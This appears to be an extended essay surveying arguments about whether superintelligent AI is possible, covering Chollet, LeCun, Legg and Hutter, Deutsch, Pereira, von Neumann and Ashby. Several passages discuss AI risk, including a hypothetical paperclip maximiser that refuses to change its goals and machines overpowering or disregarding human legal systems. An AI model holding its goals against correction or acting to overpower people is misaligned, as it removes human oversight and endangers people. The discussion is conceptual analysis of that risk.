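If the coin turns out to be fair, the more general methods need not do much worse than guessing. Chollet is right that no algorithm beats chance across all possible problems, but his conclusion doesn't follow, because we face only a small and highly patterned selection of them. Yudkowsky's list is also limited because it ranks methods of prediction, and a good predictor of sequences might be a very bad negotiator.

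A looser version of the argument relies on evolution instead of the theorem. No animal could hunt better than orcas, breed faster than bacteria and also survive in water hot enough for deep-sea microbes, so perhaps no mind could be the best at everything. But people are better than lizards at an enormous range of problems, and neither evolution nor mathematics prevented this. A superintelligence would need the same kind of advantage over people, and it could have that even if each task had a specialised program that did it better.

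### Are humans specialists too?

In December 2025 the AI researcher Yann LeCun revived the argument from specialisation, saying that general intelligence doesn't exist because human intelligence is extremely specialised. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that, under the no-free-lunch theorem, any finite system must specialise to some degree. But he argued that the brain is still general because it could in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

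LeCun answered by calculating that brains can perform only a vanishingly small fraction of possible visual tasks. The optic nerve has about a million fibres. If each is either on or off, the eye can send 2^1,000,000 different patterns. A yes-or-no visual task assigns an answer to each pattern, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible tasks. He estimated that a full description of the brain's connections would take at most about 3.2 × 10^15 bits, so brains can perform at most 2^(3.2 × 10^15) of those tasks.

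The calculation is sound, but it has the same weakness as Chollet's use of the theorem. Nearly all of those tasks are patternless lists of answers, and writing one down would take about 10^301,030 bits. The observable universe has around 10^80 atoms, so no physical system could perform a typical task on LeCun's list. Hassabis's standard, by contrast, is too easy to meet. An old laptop with unlimited memory could also run any program without being highly intelligent.

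LeCun said the disagreement was largely about vocabulary. He objects to calling human-level intelligence "general", but he has long expected machines to surpass people eventually. Even if humans are specialists, a machine with a wider range could beat them at their own speciality.

### Chollet's octopus

Chollet's essay also argues, without relying on the theorem, that intelligence is situational, meaning that it belongs to a particular body, environment, upbringing and culture. A newborn human brain put into an octopus at the bottom of the ocean might not survive more than a few days. Children who grow up without human company do not learn to speak or think as other people do. Chollet adds that people with exceptionally high IQs do not have exceptional power over the world. He therefore expects that an AI with a superhuman brain, living in a human body in modern society, would probably achieve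 no more than a smart contemporary person.

Yudkowsky replies in MIRI's article that people, unlike octopuses, have walked on the Moon, though evolution never prepared them for it. People could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot from a console with simple controls, as they learn to drive cars and fly planes. He also argues that human babies have nearly always grown up among other humans, so there was no selection pressure for them to be born with what that company reliably supplied. The failure of an isolated child therefore doesn't tell us how much upbringing a designed mind would need.

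Yudkowsky argues that even people with very high IQs have brains that are "the same make and model of car" as everyone else's. Einstein's brain was not a hundred times larger than average or ten thousand times faster. The achievements of the cleverest humans therefore can't show what a very different mind could do, just as studying the cleverest chimpanzees would not have shown that humans could build rockets.

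He also points to AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go in three days by playing against itself, and surpassed what people had learned about the game over centuries. He sees no sharp difference between this and learning to reason or do science. But Go does differ sharply, because it has fixed rules, so a computer can simulate millions of games and know for certain who won each one. Nobody can simulate political careers this way, and a drug trial can take ten years. Chollet has a good point if he means that a new mind may need time to learn from its surroundings, which could slow down an explosion.

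We can still compare two minds by putting them in the same situation. Chollet does this himself when he imagines an AI and a smart person in the same kind of body and society. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he later proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a stated range of tasks, given what it knew beforehand.

### A formula for intelligence

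Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, and Marcus Hutter tried to define a scale that covers every possible agent. In 2007 they described intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expressed this as a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ_μ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

- π is the agent, a rule that chooses the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is an environment, a program that takes in the agent's actions and returns observations and rewards. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward cannot exceed 1.
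- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
- K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, or shortest program length, in bits.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit halves it, so a 10-bit environment has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit one has a weight of about one in a million.
- Υ(π) is the agent's intelligence, a single number.

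The no-free-lunch theorem doesn't apply, because simple environments count for far more than complex ones. The formula also ranks all agents, including Ada and Ben. No program can calculate the score exactly, since Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable, but a scale can be meaningful even if we can only estimate positions on it.

The more serious problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in, or more exactly on the universal Turing machine that runs it, called the reference machine. Suppose one agent earns the full reward in environment A and nothing in B, and another does the reverse. If A takes 10 bits to describe and B takes 20, A counts 1,024 times as much, so the first agent gets the higher score from this pair. In a language with a short command for B, the lengths could be reversed, which would give the second agent the higher score.

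The choice of language can greatly change an environment's weight in Legg and Hutter's measure, though it hardly matters for most purposes. A program that translates between two languages has a fixed length, so the Kolmogorov complexity of any object differs by at most a fixed number of bits. Legg and Hutter put the complexity in an exponent, so a difference of 100 bits, which is trivial for a long file, can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2^100, or about 10^30.

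Jan Leike and Hutter himself showed in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that any computable agent, even one that repeats the same action forever, can score as close as you like to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to favour it. On such a machine, the shortest program describes a world that permanently stops giving rewards as soon as an agent does anything the favoured agent would not do. This world has so much weight that almost nothing else affects the score. They used the same method to show that AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, can score close to the minimum if its own reference machine is a bad one. They concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is entirely subjective.

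Such a machine is obviously rigged, and a defender could insist on a natural one, but there is no agreed definition of "natural". The formula therefore does not provide the objective scale its inventors wanted.

Leike and Hutter also proved that across all computable environments, no agent is at least as good as another everywhere and better somewhere. However foolish an agent is, we can invent a world that rewards its mistakes. This limits what the table of Ada, Ben and the machine can show. A machine can be better than people at every task on some list, but the list can't include every conceivable world.

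### Who chooses the tasks?

Dennett objects that any measure of intelligence people devise will be so anthropocentric that it distorts what it is supposed to measure. Chalmers replies that an anthropocentric measure would at least capture something we care about, so if machines are going to far surpass us on it, that conclusion is enormously important. He adds that his argument might also work with a less anthropocentric measure.

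Some human standards of intelligence are justified. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (2025) argues that it is not an anthropocentric bias to call quantum mechanics an impressive achievement, because it gave people surprising insights into nature and made semiconductors possible, and with them modern computers. Other human standards might be harder to defend. Chilson and Schwitzgebel ask why apes are not the standard for general intelligence, and note that humans can't sense electric fields in water or calculate a hundred digits of pi in their heads. There may be no fair list of abilities for comparing all possible minds. But to find out whether a machine could take over the work of scientists, generals and company directors, we only need a list of what those people do.

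In *AI as Normal Technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that intelligence is not well defined as a comparison between species, let alone measurable on one scale. They would drop the word altogether and argue that what matters is power, the ability to change one's environment. People have gained most of their power from technology, while their brains have barely changed for thousands of years. The relevant rival for an advanced AI is therefore a group of people with good tools, which may include other AI systems.

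This is a useful correction, and it makes superintelligence harder to achieve, because a machine could outperform any unaided person and still lose to a well-equipped team. But it doesn't make the comparison meaningless. Yudkowsky had also counted tools in MIRI's reply to Chollet, but as a reason to take superintelligence seriously. He notes that humans have nuclear weapons and octopuses don't, and that a similar gap between machines and people would be worrying whatever we called it.

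### Two meanings in one argument

Even if both meanings are clear, an argument can go wrong by switching between them. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accuse the standard argument for AI risk of this mistake. They set it out as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
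3. So superintelligent AI poses an existential risk for humanity.

They think the first premise is true of general intelligence, which covers everything human minds can do. The second, which Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is true of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. If "intelligence" means different things in the two premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

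They also don't think the same meaning of "intelligence" can serve for both. A being with general intelligence could think about its goals and revise them, as people do, so it might not keep just any goal. A being with purely instrumental intelligence might never become dangerous. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess and Go far better than any human but has no information about anything outside its games.

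Häggström answers that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He cannot think of any part of intelligence that does not serve some goal. An AI that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible might wonder whether to protect ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has. A superintelligent Go player could likewise consider the idea that killing everybody is bad. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", it will reject the idea as false, and the ability to reject falsehoods is part of intelligence.

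Häggström seems right that the two meanings are compatible. "General" describes how many things a mind can do, and "instrumental" describes what it uses its abilities for, so a mind could be both. His argument that such a mind would keep its goals is weaker. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maximiser could not recognise a worthier goal and adopt it. Häggström replied that an AI that did so would show that its goal had never been simply to make paperclips. This makes his claim true by definition, but leaves open whether people will build machines with goals that fixed. He also accepts that the argument may need revision if there are objective moral truths, since a superintelligent machine might discover them and act on them.

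Müller and Cannon's charge concerns the danger of superintelligence and has little bearing on whether it is possible. They think both premises are true if "intelligence" is given the meaning that suits each one, so they accept that a machine with superhuman general intelligence is a realistic prospect.

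## Is there room above human intelligence?

Even if "better than people at everything that matters" makes sense, human intelligence might be as good as intelligence gets. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) argues that anyone who accepts human-level machines but rules out superintelligence has to suppose that machine intelligence stops at roughly the human level. That could happen if every activity in which machines beat people, such as chess, had a counterpart in which people beat machines. Without an explanation, this would be a strange coincidence. Deutsch's explanation is that human thought is already universal and there is no higher kind of thought to reach. But his argument allows other minds to be millions of times faster than ours, and neither mathematics nor physics gives a good reason to think human intelligence is near the limit.

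### Deutsch's universal explainers

Deutsch, a founder of quantum computing, doesn't doubt that machines can think. In an essay on the Oxford Martin School's website, he writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with the full range of human mental abilities, must be possible. What he denies is that an AGI could think anything that people can't. Deutsch (2019), in *Beyond Reward and Punishment*, gives a short version of the argument, and his books and interviews fill in the rest:

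1. A universal computer can simulate any physical object as accurately as we like, given enough time and memory.
2. The brain is a physical object, and thinking is a form of computation.
3. The brain is itself a universal computer, so apart from limits of speed and memory it can run any program that another computer can run.
4. People are universal explainers, who can explain anything that can be explained.
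5. So any other mind can differ from ours only in speed and memory.
6. Technology can give people as much speed and memory as any other mind has.

Deutsch treats the first step as a claim about physics, which could turn out to be wrong. In *The Deutsch Files II*, he told Naval (2024) that aliens might have faster computers with more memory, but ours can already compute anything theirs can unless quantum theory is mistaken. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, reject arguments for AGI that rely on this principle. They hold that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model of ours can capture, and conclude that AGI is mathematically impossible. If they are right, Deutsch's argument fails and superintelligent machines are impossible, though a superior biological mind would still be possible.

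The third step is not enough to support Deutsch's conclusion, because a laptop is also a universal computer and it explains nothing. He also needs the fourth step, which is about software. He follows the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that people create knowledge by guessing and then criticising their guesses. Deutsch infers that all thinking beings, biological or artificial, must create understanding in fundamentally the same way, so a superior mind could guess and criticise faster but would have no better method.

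The astrophysicist Martin Rees disagrees, suggesting that some aspects of reality may be beyond our brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, an online discussion, quotes Deutsch's reply from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. If we lack only speed and memory, computers can help us, as pencil and paper have for centuries. If the problem goes deeper, then part of the world is inexplicable, and Deutsch thinks believing this is no better than believing in the supernatural.

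This reply confuses "humans can't explain it" with "nobody can explain it". Rees claims only that humans can't, and quantum theory isn't supernatural just because chimpanzees can't follow it. Deutsch would answer that chimpanzees can't explain anything, while people have crossed the final threshold. He may be right, but he is partly guessing, since he finds it conceivable that universality comes in several levels. He knows of no plausible argument that it does, and "tentatively" assumes that it doesn't.

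The science journalist John Horgan objects in Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* that natural selection designed us to reproduce, not to understand black holes. This is a reason to expect limits on our understanding, but we can't use it to work out where they are. The same reasoning would have led us to expect to understand nothing about black holes, and we understand quite a lot. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives the name Strong Explanatory Optimism to the view that people with enough time, good explanations and memory aids could understand any future AI.

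### Thirty-two million years for one second

Even if Deutsch is right about all of this, his conclusion excludes "limits of speed and memory", and those limits are enormous. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, cites estimates that the brain performs between 10^15 and 10^16 operations a second. At the lower figure, a person simulating a brain with pencil and paper at one operation a second would need 10^15 seconds, or about 32 million years, to simulate one second of brain activity. Eight hours of thought would take about 900 billion years, more than sixty times the age of the universe.

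The person can therefore follow the other mind in principle, but will never finish following even one of its thoughts. In *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), Yampolskiy notes that the Church-Turing thesis, which equates what people can compute with what Turing machines can compute, assumes a person with infinite resources. He argues in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that real people will not understand some of a superintelligence's explanations, even if they could given infinite time.

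Aaronson makes a similar point about the Turing test, in which a computer tries to pass for a person in conversation. A computer could pass an hour-long test by looking up its replies in a table that has a sensible one for every possible conversation of up to an hour. The table would be too big for any universe like ours, but it is finite, so such a program is possible in principle. Aaronson concludes in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) that anyone who thinks a computer can't pass the test has to argue from the resources it would need. It seems fair to ask the same of Deutsch, who thinks people can do whatever other minds can.

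Also, the person with the pencil probably would not understand anything. One participant in the online discussion compares the case to the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese answers Chinese questions by following written rules. Another example from the discussion is a kindergartner who is taught the symbol manipulations behind semiconductor physics. The child could perform every step but would not know what the steps were for, and could not work them out again after forgetting them.

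Deutsch can reply that people don't have to use a pencil, because any technology that makes a computer faster than the brain can also make the brain faster. He said this in *David Deutsch*, when the podcaster Patel asked him why AIs would be no more fundamentally intelligent than people. He added that if another mind had special hardware for some kind of insight, we could build a device that sends the same signals and connect it to our own neurons. Patel doubted that anyone could expand brains so easily. Hutter points out that if a person's artificial parts keep growing, they will eventually do nearly all the thinking, and the biological brain will become superfluous. A person whose brain ran a million times faster would be a superintelligence by Bostrom's definition, so Deutsch's sixth step, if true, describes a way to create superintelligence.

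Patel also cited a literacy survey in which more than a fifth of American adults couldn't add up a bank deposit slip, and asked whether those adults could have invented quantum computing. Deutsch said that those without brain damage could have, if they had wanted to and had absorbed the necessary culture. He thinks the difference between people is in their software. Patel replied that the IQs of identical twins who grow up in different families correlate at about 0.8, which suggests a difference in hardware. Deutsch said that the twins might share some trait that affects how parents treat them, and that no researcher has controlled for it.

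Patel's explanation is simpler, but Deutsch's position has an awkward consequence even if he is right. He guesses that an ape's brain could run a human mind if somebody rewired it neuron by neuron. On his view, then, most of the difference between a bewildered student and a great physicist, or even between an ape and a person, is a difference in software on fairly similar hardware. Two universal explainers can therefore differ greatly in what they manage to explain. The one who is behind could catch up by learning, but this takes time, and the other can keep learning too.

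### The Manhattan Project in a second

Chalmers imagines a being that matches the Manhattan Project's work in one second. It would need only speed and numbers, not any thought that a human physicist couldn't have. The project took five years, or about 158 million seconds, so the being would be equivalent to several hundred excellent physicists who each think 158 million times faster than normal.

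The Manhattan Project also required physical work. The United States had to build factories, separate uranium and test a bomb, and thinking faster doesn't make a chemical plant run faster. Hutter adds that if a mind speeds up and its surroundings do not, it gets less information for each hour of its own thinking time. It can reflect for longer on each observation, but there may be a limit to what it can learn from so few. He also sees no clear connection between the number of people who make a decision and how intelligent the decision is, and three hundred copies of a physicist might all make the same mistake.

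These are good reasons to think the being would need more than a second to produce a bomb. But they matter less in mathematics or programming, where a mind can test many of its ideas without waiting for anything outside the computer. Even in physics, the being would finish all the thinking before its first experiment was ready.

Deutsch calls it a fallacy to worry that better hardware will make AGIs uniquely dangerous, because the same technology will accelerate human thought. His argument depends on people getting their upgrades at about the same time as the machines. If a machine became 158 million times faster than us a week before we could catch up, it would have three million years of thinking time in that week.

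People who worry about advanced AI can therefore accept everything Deutsch says about universality. Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence by how well a machine predicts and steers events, so it needn't have any thoughts that humans couldn't understand. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) also uses a performance standard, which is the best that a large, well-coordinated group of people recruited from all of humanity could achieve. Machines could exceed that standard through speed, memory and numbers alone.

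An advantage can also be decisive without any difference in kind. Some human societies have invaded and conquered others whose people had the same kind of brain. Hanson suggested that people could protect themselves from superior machines through the existing legal system, but Chalmers doubted that the machines would have much reason to respect it, and cited such invasions.

Deutsch accepts that AGIs could be very dangerous, "exactly as humans are". He thinks we can avoid disaster by giving them full human rights and raising them as members of an open society, since members of such a society have no inherent tendency to violence. This argument is about what AGIs would want to do, so it gives us no reason to think they would be unable to overpower us.

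### Tic-tac-toe, chess and AIXI

Hutter considers a different reason there might be no room above us, which is that intelligence may have a maximum. In a world that consisted only of tic-tac-toe, it clearly would. Nobody can play better than a player who always makes the best move, and most adults can learn to do that in an afternoon, so even a computer a billion times faster would only draw with them.

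Chess has a perfect strategy too. A player would follow every possible line of play to the end of the game, assume that both sides choose the best moves, and pick the move with the best guaranteed result. No existing computer can do this, because there are too many lines. Hutter thinks the universe might contain enough matter to build a perfect chess player, but probably not a perfect Go player. So chess has a ceiling that players can approach but in practice never reach. The best human players are well below it, since imperfect programs now beat all of them. If the rest of life is like tic-tac-toe, humans may already be at the ceiling, but if it is like chess, they are probably far below it.

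Hutter's candidate for the best possible agent is AIXI, which has the highest possible score on the Legg-Hutter measure. AIXI considers every program that could have produced everything it has observed so far, gives more weight to the shorter ones, and takes the action with the greatest expected total reward. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter describes AIXI as a mathematical "solution" to the problem of AI, but more a theory than an algorithm because it is only "limit-computable". This means that a program can get closer and closer to AIXI's choices, but there is no general way to tell when it has reached them.

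If no agent can score higher than AIXI, then intelligence has an upper bound, but that bound comes from the scale. Legg and Hutter allow a total reward of at most 1 in any environment, so no agent can average more than 1, just as nobody can score more than 100% in an exam. At face value the bound would make an intelligence explosion impossible, but it doesn't tell us how far below it humans are.

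The claim that AIXI is the best agent is also weaker than it looks. In a 2012 paper, Hutter called it optimal partly because no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some, but his later proof with Leike means the same is true of every agent.

Even if intelligence has a maximum, small gains near it can matter a great deal. Hutter imagines a chess program whose intelligence I rises towards a maximum of 1. If we measure it by 1/(1 − I) instead, a rise from 0.9 to 0.99 to 0.999 becomes a rise from 10 to 100 to 1,000, with no upper limit. He finds the original scale more plausible, because 0.999 seems only a little better than 0.99. But how much better it is depends on the task. Suppose I is the chance of getting one step of a job right, and the job has a hundred steps that must all be right. At 0.9, the system finishes about one job in 38,000. At 0.99 it finishes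 37% of them, and at 0.999 it finishes 90%. Hutter also suggests that in a society of agents close to AIXI, a tiny advantage might decide which survive.

Hutter isn't sure where humans stand on the scale. People often judge behaviour irrational and later find that it served the person's actual goal, so perhaps we are already nearly as good as possible at achieving our goals. Hutter writes that he doubts this "but cannot rule it out either". If it were true, people could record a society of superfast minds, play the recording in slow motion and understand it.

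He doubts this because humans are more intelligent than dogs, and dogs are more intelligent than worms, in ways that speed alone doesn't explain. He knows of no good argument that this progression ends with us. McDermott is sceptical about superintelligence, but agrees that it would be surprising if the lowest level of intelligence that can produce a civilisation were also the highest possible. We seem to be fairly close to that lowest level, because our ancestors went hundreds of thousands of years without building a city. These arguments don't prove that there is room above human intelligence, but the evidence against it is much weaker.

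### What physics allows

Physical limits would matter if human brains were already close to them. Hutter says modern physics raises severe barriers to infinite computation, but that today's computers are very far from them. Turning the whole planet into the best computers physics allows would make it vastly different from the present world, even though its computing power would be finite.

The physicist Seth Lloyd calculated in 2000 that a kilogram of matter can perform at most about 5 × 10^50 operations a second. Nobody expects to build such a computer, which would be about as hot as a nuclear explosion, but the limit is far above the brain, which weighs more than a kilogram and performs perhaps 10^16 operations a second. Chalmers's one-second Manhattan Project, with 300 physicists, would need about 5 × 10^26 operations a second, a trillion trillion times less than Lloyd's limit. Nerve signals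 are also slow, travelling at about 100 metres a second at most, while signals in a cable can travel at more than half the speed of light.

This headroom for computing may not all be headroom for intelligence. Hutter points out that extra computing power leads to better decisions only if the algorithm uses it well, and many algorithms stop improving well short of the best answer. The computer scientist Toby Walsh argues in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016) that some problems grow too quickly for any increase in power to keep up. If each extra item in a planning problem doubles the work, a computer that is 10^15 times faster can handle only about 50 more items in the same time, because 2^50 is about 10^15. Programs often look for a good answer instead of the perfect one, but Walsh notes that for some problems even a superhuman intelligence couldn't find a good approximation.

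Walsh is right that a superintelligence would find many things impossible. But people face the same problems with far less computing power, so these limits wouldn't hold the machine to human level. They suggest its advantage would be modest in some kinds of work and enormous in others.

### Would we expect to find ourselves below average?

Pereira (2017), in *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence*, tries to infer from our own existence that superintelligence will never exist. He starts from Bostrom's self-sampling assumption, that you should reason as if you were a random sample from all the observers in your reference class, the group you could have been a member of. Suppose a gene has two variants, and 95% of people have the same one. If you know which variant you have but not which is more common, you should be 95% confident that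 yours is the common one.

Humans are not typical observers, however, because animals that probably have some consciousness greatly outnumber us. Pereira therefore counts amounts of conscious experience instead of individuals, so that a human moment counts for more than a mouse's. The argument then runs:

1. If we create one superintelligent AI, many will follow.
2. If there are many, most conscious experience in the whole of time and space will be theirs.
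3. We should expect our own minds to be fairly typical of conscious experience, so most of it probably isn't theirs.
4. So we probably won't create a superintelligent AI.

Pereira adds that the argument also makes human-level AI somewhat less likely, just as learning that a road is under 100 miles long makes it less likely to be over 10 miles. He does not claim to have found a specific obstacle. Superintelligence may be very hard to build, or civilisations may destroy themselves first.

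The second premise requires superintelligent machines to be conscious. Searle designed his Chinese room argument to show that no digital computer understands anything. Pereira replies that single neurons don't understand anything either, and that even if Searle is right, engineers could build conscious machines that work more like brains. But this shows only that the machines could be conscious. If their designers chose a kind that wasn't, billions of them could exist without making human experience any less typical.

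The machines might also run so many simulations of people that human-level minds remained common, especially since the simulations would take computing power away from superintelligent minds. Pereira answers that no computer can simulate a universe as complex as its own in real time, so simulated worlds would probably contain too little conscious experience to outweigh that of the superintelligent machines. A simulation could hold more minds if it left out most of the detail of their surroundings, but he sees no reason to think we live in such a simulation.

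The choice of reference class matters more. Pereira chooses the widest one, all conscious observers everywhere and at all times, because we are asking why we are ourselves and not some other kind of conscious being. If we instead chose people who live before the first superintelligence, every member of the class would be human whether or not superintelligence came later, so our being human would not be evidence either way. Pereira's weighting is also suspicious. He admits that he needs it to make humans typical, and that nobody knows whether human experience outweighs that of all the other animals. If it doesn't, we are already unusual, and being unusual again in the future would be less surprising.

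Pereira defends the use of future observers with an example from the philosopher John Leslie. An experimenter gives emeralds to three people in one century and to five thousand in a later one. If you receive an emerald and don't know which century you live in, you should bet on the later one. That bet is right, but both groups certainly exist in Leslie's story, whereas we are trying to find out whether superintelligence will exist.

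We can change the story to match. Three people get emeralds now, and the experimenter will toss a fair coin next century and give out the other five thousand only if it lands heads. You know you are one of the first three. You would be a very unusual recipient if the coin landed heads, so the self-sampling assumption gives heads a probability of 0.06%, even though the coin is fair and nobody has tossed it yet. Bostrom, whom Pereira quotes, accepts that beliefs about distant observers can sometimes affect what we should believe about a coin toss. Most people would probably prefer to keep the probability at 50%.

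The self-indication assumption, which treats your existence as evidence that many observers exist, gives that answer. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to it in a different debate about how easily intelligence evolves. The table applies both rules to an invented case in which superintelligence starts out with a 50% chance. Humans have one unit of conscious experience, other animals have another, and superintelligent machines, if built, would bring the total to a million.

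| | No superintelligence | Superintelligence is common |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 50% | 50% |
| Total conscious experience | 2 units | 1,000,000 units |
| Human share of it | 1 in 2 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Probability after self-sampling alone | 99.9998% | 0.0002% |
| Probability with self-indication as well | 50% | 50% |

Self-sampling counts against the crowded future because our share of it is small, while self-indication counts in its favour because that future is so large. The two effects cancel exactly because the amount of human experience is the same whether or not the future is crowded.

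Self-indication also has strange results. If one theory of the universe implied a trillion times as many observers as its rival, the rule would make us almost certain of that theory before any experiment. Philosophers haven't agreed on which rule to use, so Pereira's argument may deserve some weight. But it has no bearing on whether a superior mind is possible, because it would work just as well if every civilisation knew how to build superintelligence and chose not to.

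## Can a mind build one more intelligent than itself?

If a mind can't build one more intelligent than itself, people can't build a superintelligence, even if one could exist. In 1641, Descartes used a version of the idea that a maker must be greater than what it makes. He argued that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, so only God could have caused his idea of God. But a maker doesn't have to be more intelligent than what it makes. People have built machines that play chess far better than they do, and evolution produced people without having any intelligence at all. Modern versions of the argument are narrower, but none of them shows that people can't build a superintelligence.

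### Lovelace's objection

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". Later writers turned this into the claim that a machine can *only* do what we know how to order it to do, which would mean that its abilities could never go beyond its programmer's know-how. Turing points out in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950) that Lovelace didn't use the word "only".

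Turing replies that machines often surprise him. He thinks the objection assumes that anyone who knows a fact also knows everything that follows from it. This is plainly untrue of chess, because the rules fit on a page but nobody knows whether White can force a win.

Turing's more important reply is that a programmer can order a machine to learn. He estimated that sixty people would need fifty years to write an adult mind by hand, if they made no mistakes. He suggested instead writing a program that resembled a child's mind and then teaching it. The teacher would often be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", so the pupil could acquire skills that the teacher didn't know how to program.

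Turing also compared minds to atomic piles. In a small pile, a neutron from outside causes a disturbance that dies away, but in a pile above the critical size the disturbance keeps growing. Similarly, if each idea leads to 0.9 others on average, one idea from outside produces ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) before the process stops, but if each leads to 1.1 others, it may never stop. Turing thought most human minds were below the critical size, and asked whether a machine could be above it. He admitted that this was a recitation "tending to produce belief" rather than an argument.

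### Von Neumann's threshold

In his 1949 lectures in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata*, the mathematician John von Neumann had already proposed a threshold of this kind for machines that build machines. He imagined an automaton in a large container of floating elementary parts, which it picks up and puts together. The parts come in ten to fifteen kinds, including simple neurons, muscles, and devices that make or cut connections. Von Neumann asked whether the automaton could build something as complicated as itself. By "complication" he meant how involved an object's operations are, not how involved the object itself is. He conceded that the concept was vague and unscientific.

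Two opposite answers both seem obvious. Animals have offspring as complex as themselves, and over millions of years some lines of descent have become much more complex. But a machine tool is more complex than the parts it makes. A machine that builds another machine seems to need both a complete plan of it and the equipment to carry out that plan, so complexity should fall with every generation.

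Von Neumann's solution combines four things:

- A constructor builds any automaton whose description it receives.
- A copier duplicates any description without interpreting it.
- A controller makes the constructor build from a description, makes the copier duplicate that description, and puts the duplicate into the new automaton.
- The description covers the constructor, the copier and the controller.

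Together they produce a complete copy of themselves. The copier duplicates the description, so the description doesn't have to contain a description of itself, which would have to contain another, and so on. Biologists later found that cells use DNA in the same two ways, as instructions and as a text to copy. If the description also includes plans for an extra device, D, the automaton builds a copy of itself with D attached, even though it has no D of its own.

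Von Neumann concluded that automata below a certain level of complication can produce only simpler ones, while those above it can produce more complicated ones, in a process that might become "explosive". *The Von Neumann Threshold of Self-Reproducing Systems* formalizes this idea by defining a quantity called generation rank and proving that rank falls from parent to offspring in most cases, unless the parent's rank reaches a threshold.

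So there is no general law that products must be simpler than their makers. But someone or something must supply the plans for D. In nature, random copying errors supply new plans and natural selection discards most of them. If D is a better mind, supplying the plans is the whole problem. Von Neumann's result also doesn't establish whether people are above the threshold for intelligence. Chalmers calls the possibility that we are below it "failure of takeoff".

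### Ashby's amplifier

Scientific American's *To Beat a Computer at Chess, Prevent It from Learning* (1950) suggested that a chess machine "might well defeat the program designer". Two years later the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby wrote a paper on whether this was possible and, more broadly, whether a machine could show more design than its designer had put into it. One traditional argument for the existence of God assumes that nothing can. Ashby answered that a machine can if it uses information from its own experience, because its real designer is then the human designer together with the environment.

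Ashby (1956), in *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier*, explains how a mind could build one more intelligent than itself. He treats solving a problem as selecting the answer from a set of possibilities. Producing possibilities is easy. He calculated that if we read the left and right turns of colliding molecules as a code, a cubic centimetre of air produces the equation cos²x + sin²x = 1 more than 100,000 times a second. It produces false equations just as often, so the intelligence lies in selecting the true ones.

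We can measure selection in bits. If you know two plumbers, Brown and Green, and decide to ring Green, you have made a selection of one bit. Your secretary then finds Green's number among 50,000 in the directory, which is a selection of log₂ 50,000, or 15.6 bits, so your one bit has led to 15.6. Ashby compares this to a stoker, who shovels coal with his own muscles but keeps a whole factory running. The designer of a problem-solving machine likewise only has to specify what counts as a solution and build something that keeps changing until it finds one.

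Ashby had built a small example, the homeostat, from four connected boxes with a needle on each. Whenever the needles failed to settle in the centre, the machine switched to another of about 300,000 random settings. Ashby hadn't worked out which settings would work.

The obvious objection is that random search takes too long, which is true when a complex solution can only be tested as a whole. A solution with a thousand components and a hundred options for each has 100^1,000 possible combinations, more than any computer could try. But if each component can be tested separately, there are only 100,000 options to try, which takes little more than a day at one per second. Ashby expected many real problems to divide, at least partly, into components that can be tested separately.

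Ashby's scheme needs a test for success. The rules of chess provide one, and his test for a well-run economy included having fewer than 100,000 people out of work. A test for "more intelligent than I am" is harder to write, though a builder could use thousands of tests of separate abilities. In the simpler case of draughts, Arthur Samuel, an engineer at IBM, reported in 1959 that a program could learn in eight to ten hours of machine time to play better than the person who wrote it.

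### Billions of brains

Chollet's 2017 essay contains the best-known recent version of the argument, apart from Bringsjord's, which depends on classes of computing machine. In a passage that Mind Matters (2018) quotes, he calls it an empirical fact that no human brain "on its own" can design something more intelligent than itself. He argues that if any could, one of the billions of people who have lived would have done it.

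A commenter in *The Impossibility of the Intelligence Explosion*, a forum discussion of the essay, objects that the same reasoning would rule out ever solving any unsolved problem. By 1900, billions of people had also failed to build an aeroplane. There also haven't been billions of trials, because most people who ever lived died before the first electronic computer, and very few of the rest have tried to design an intelligent machine.

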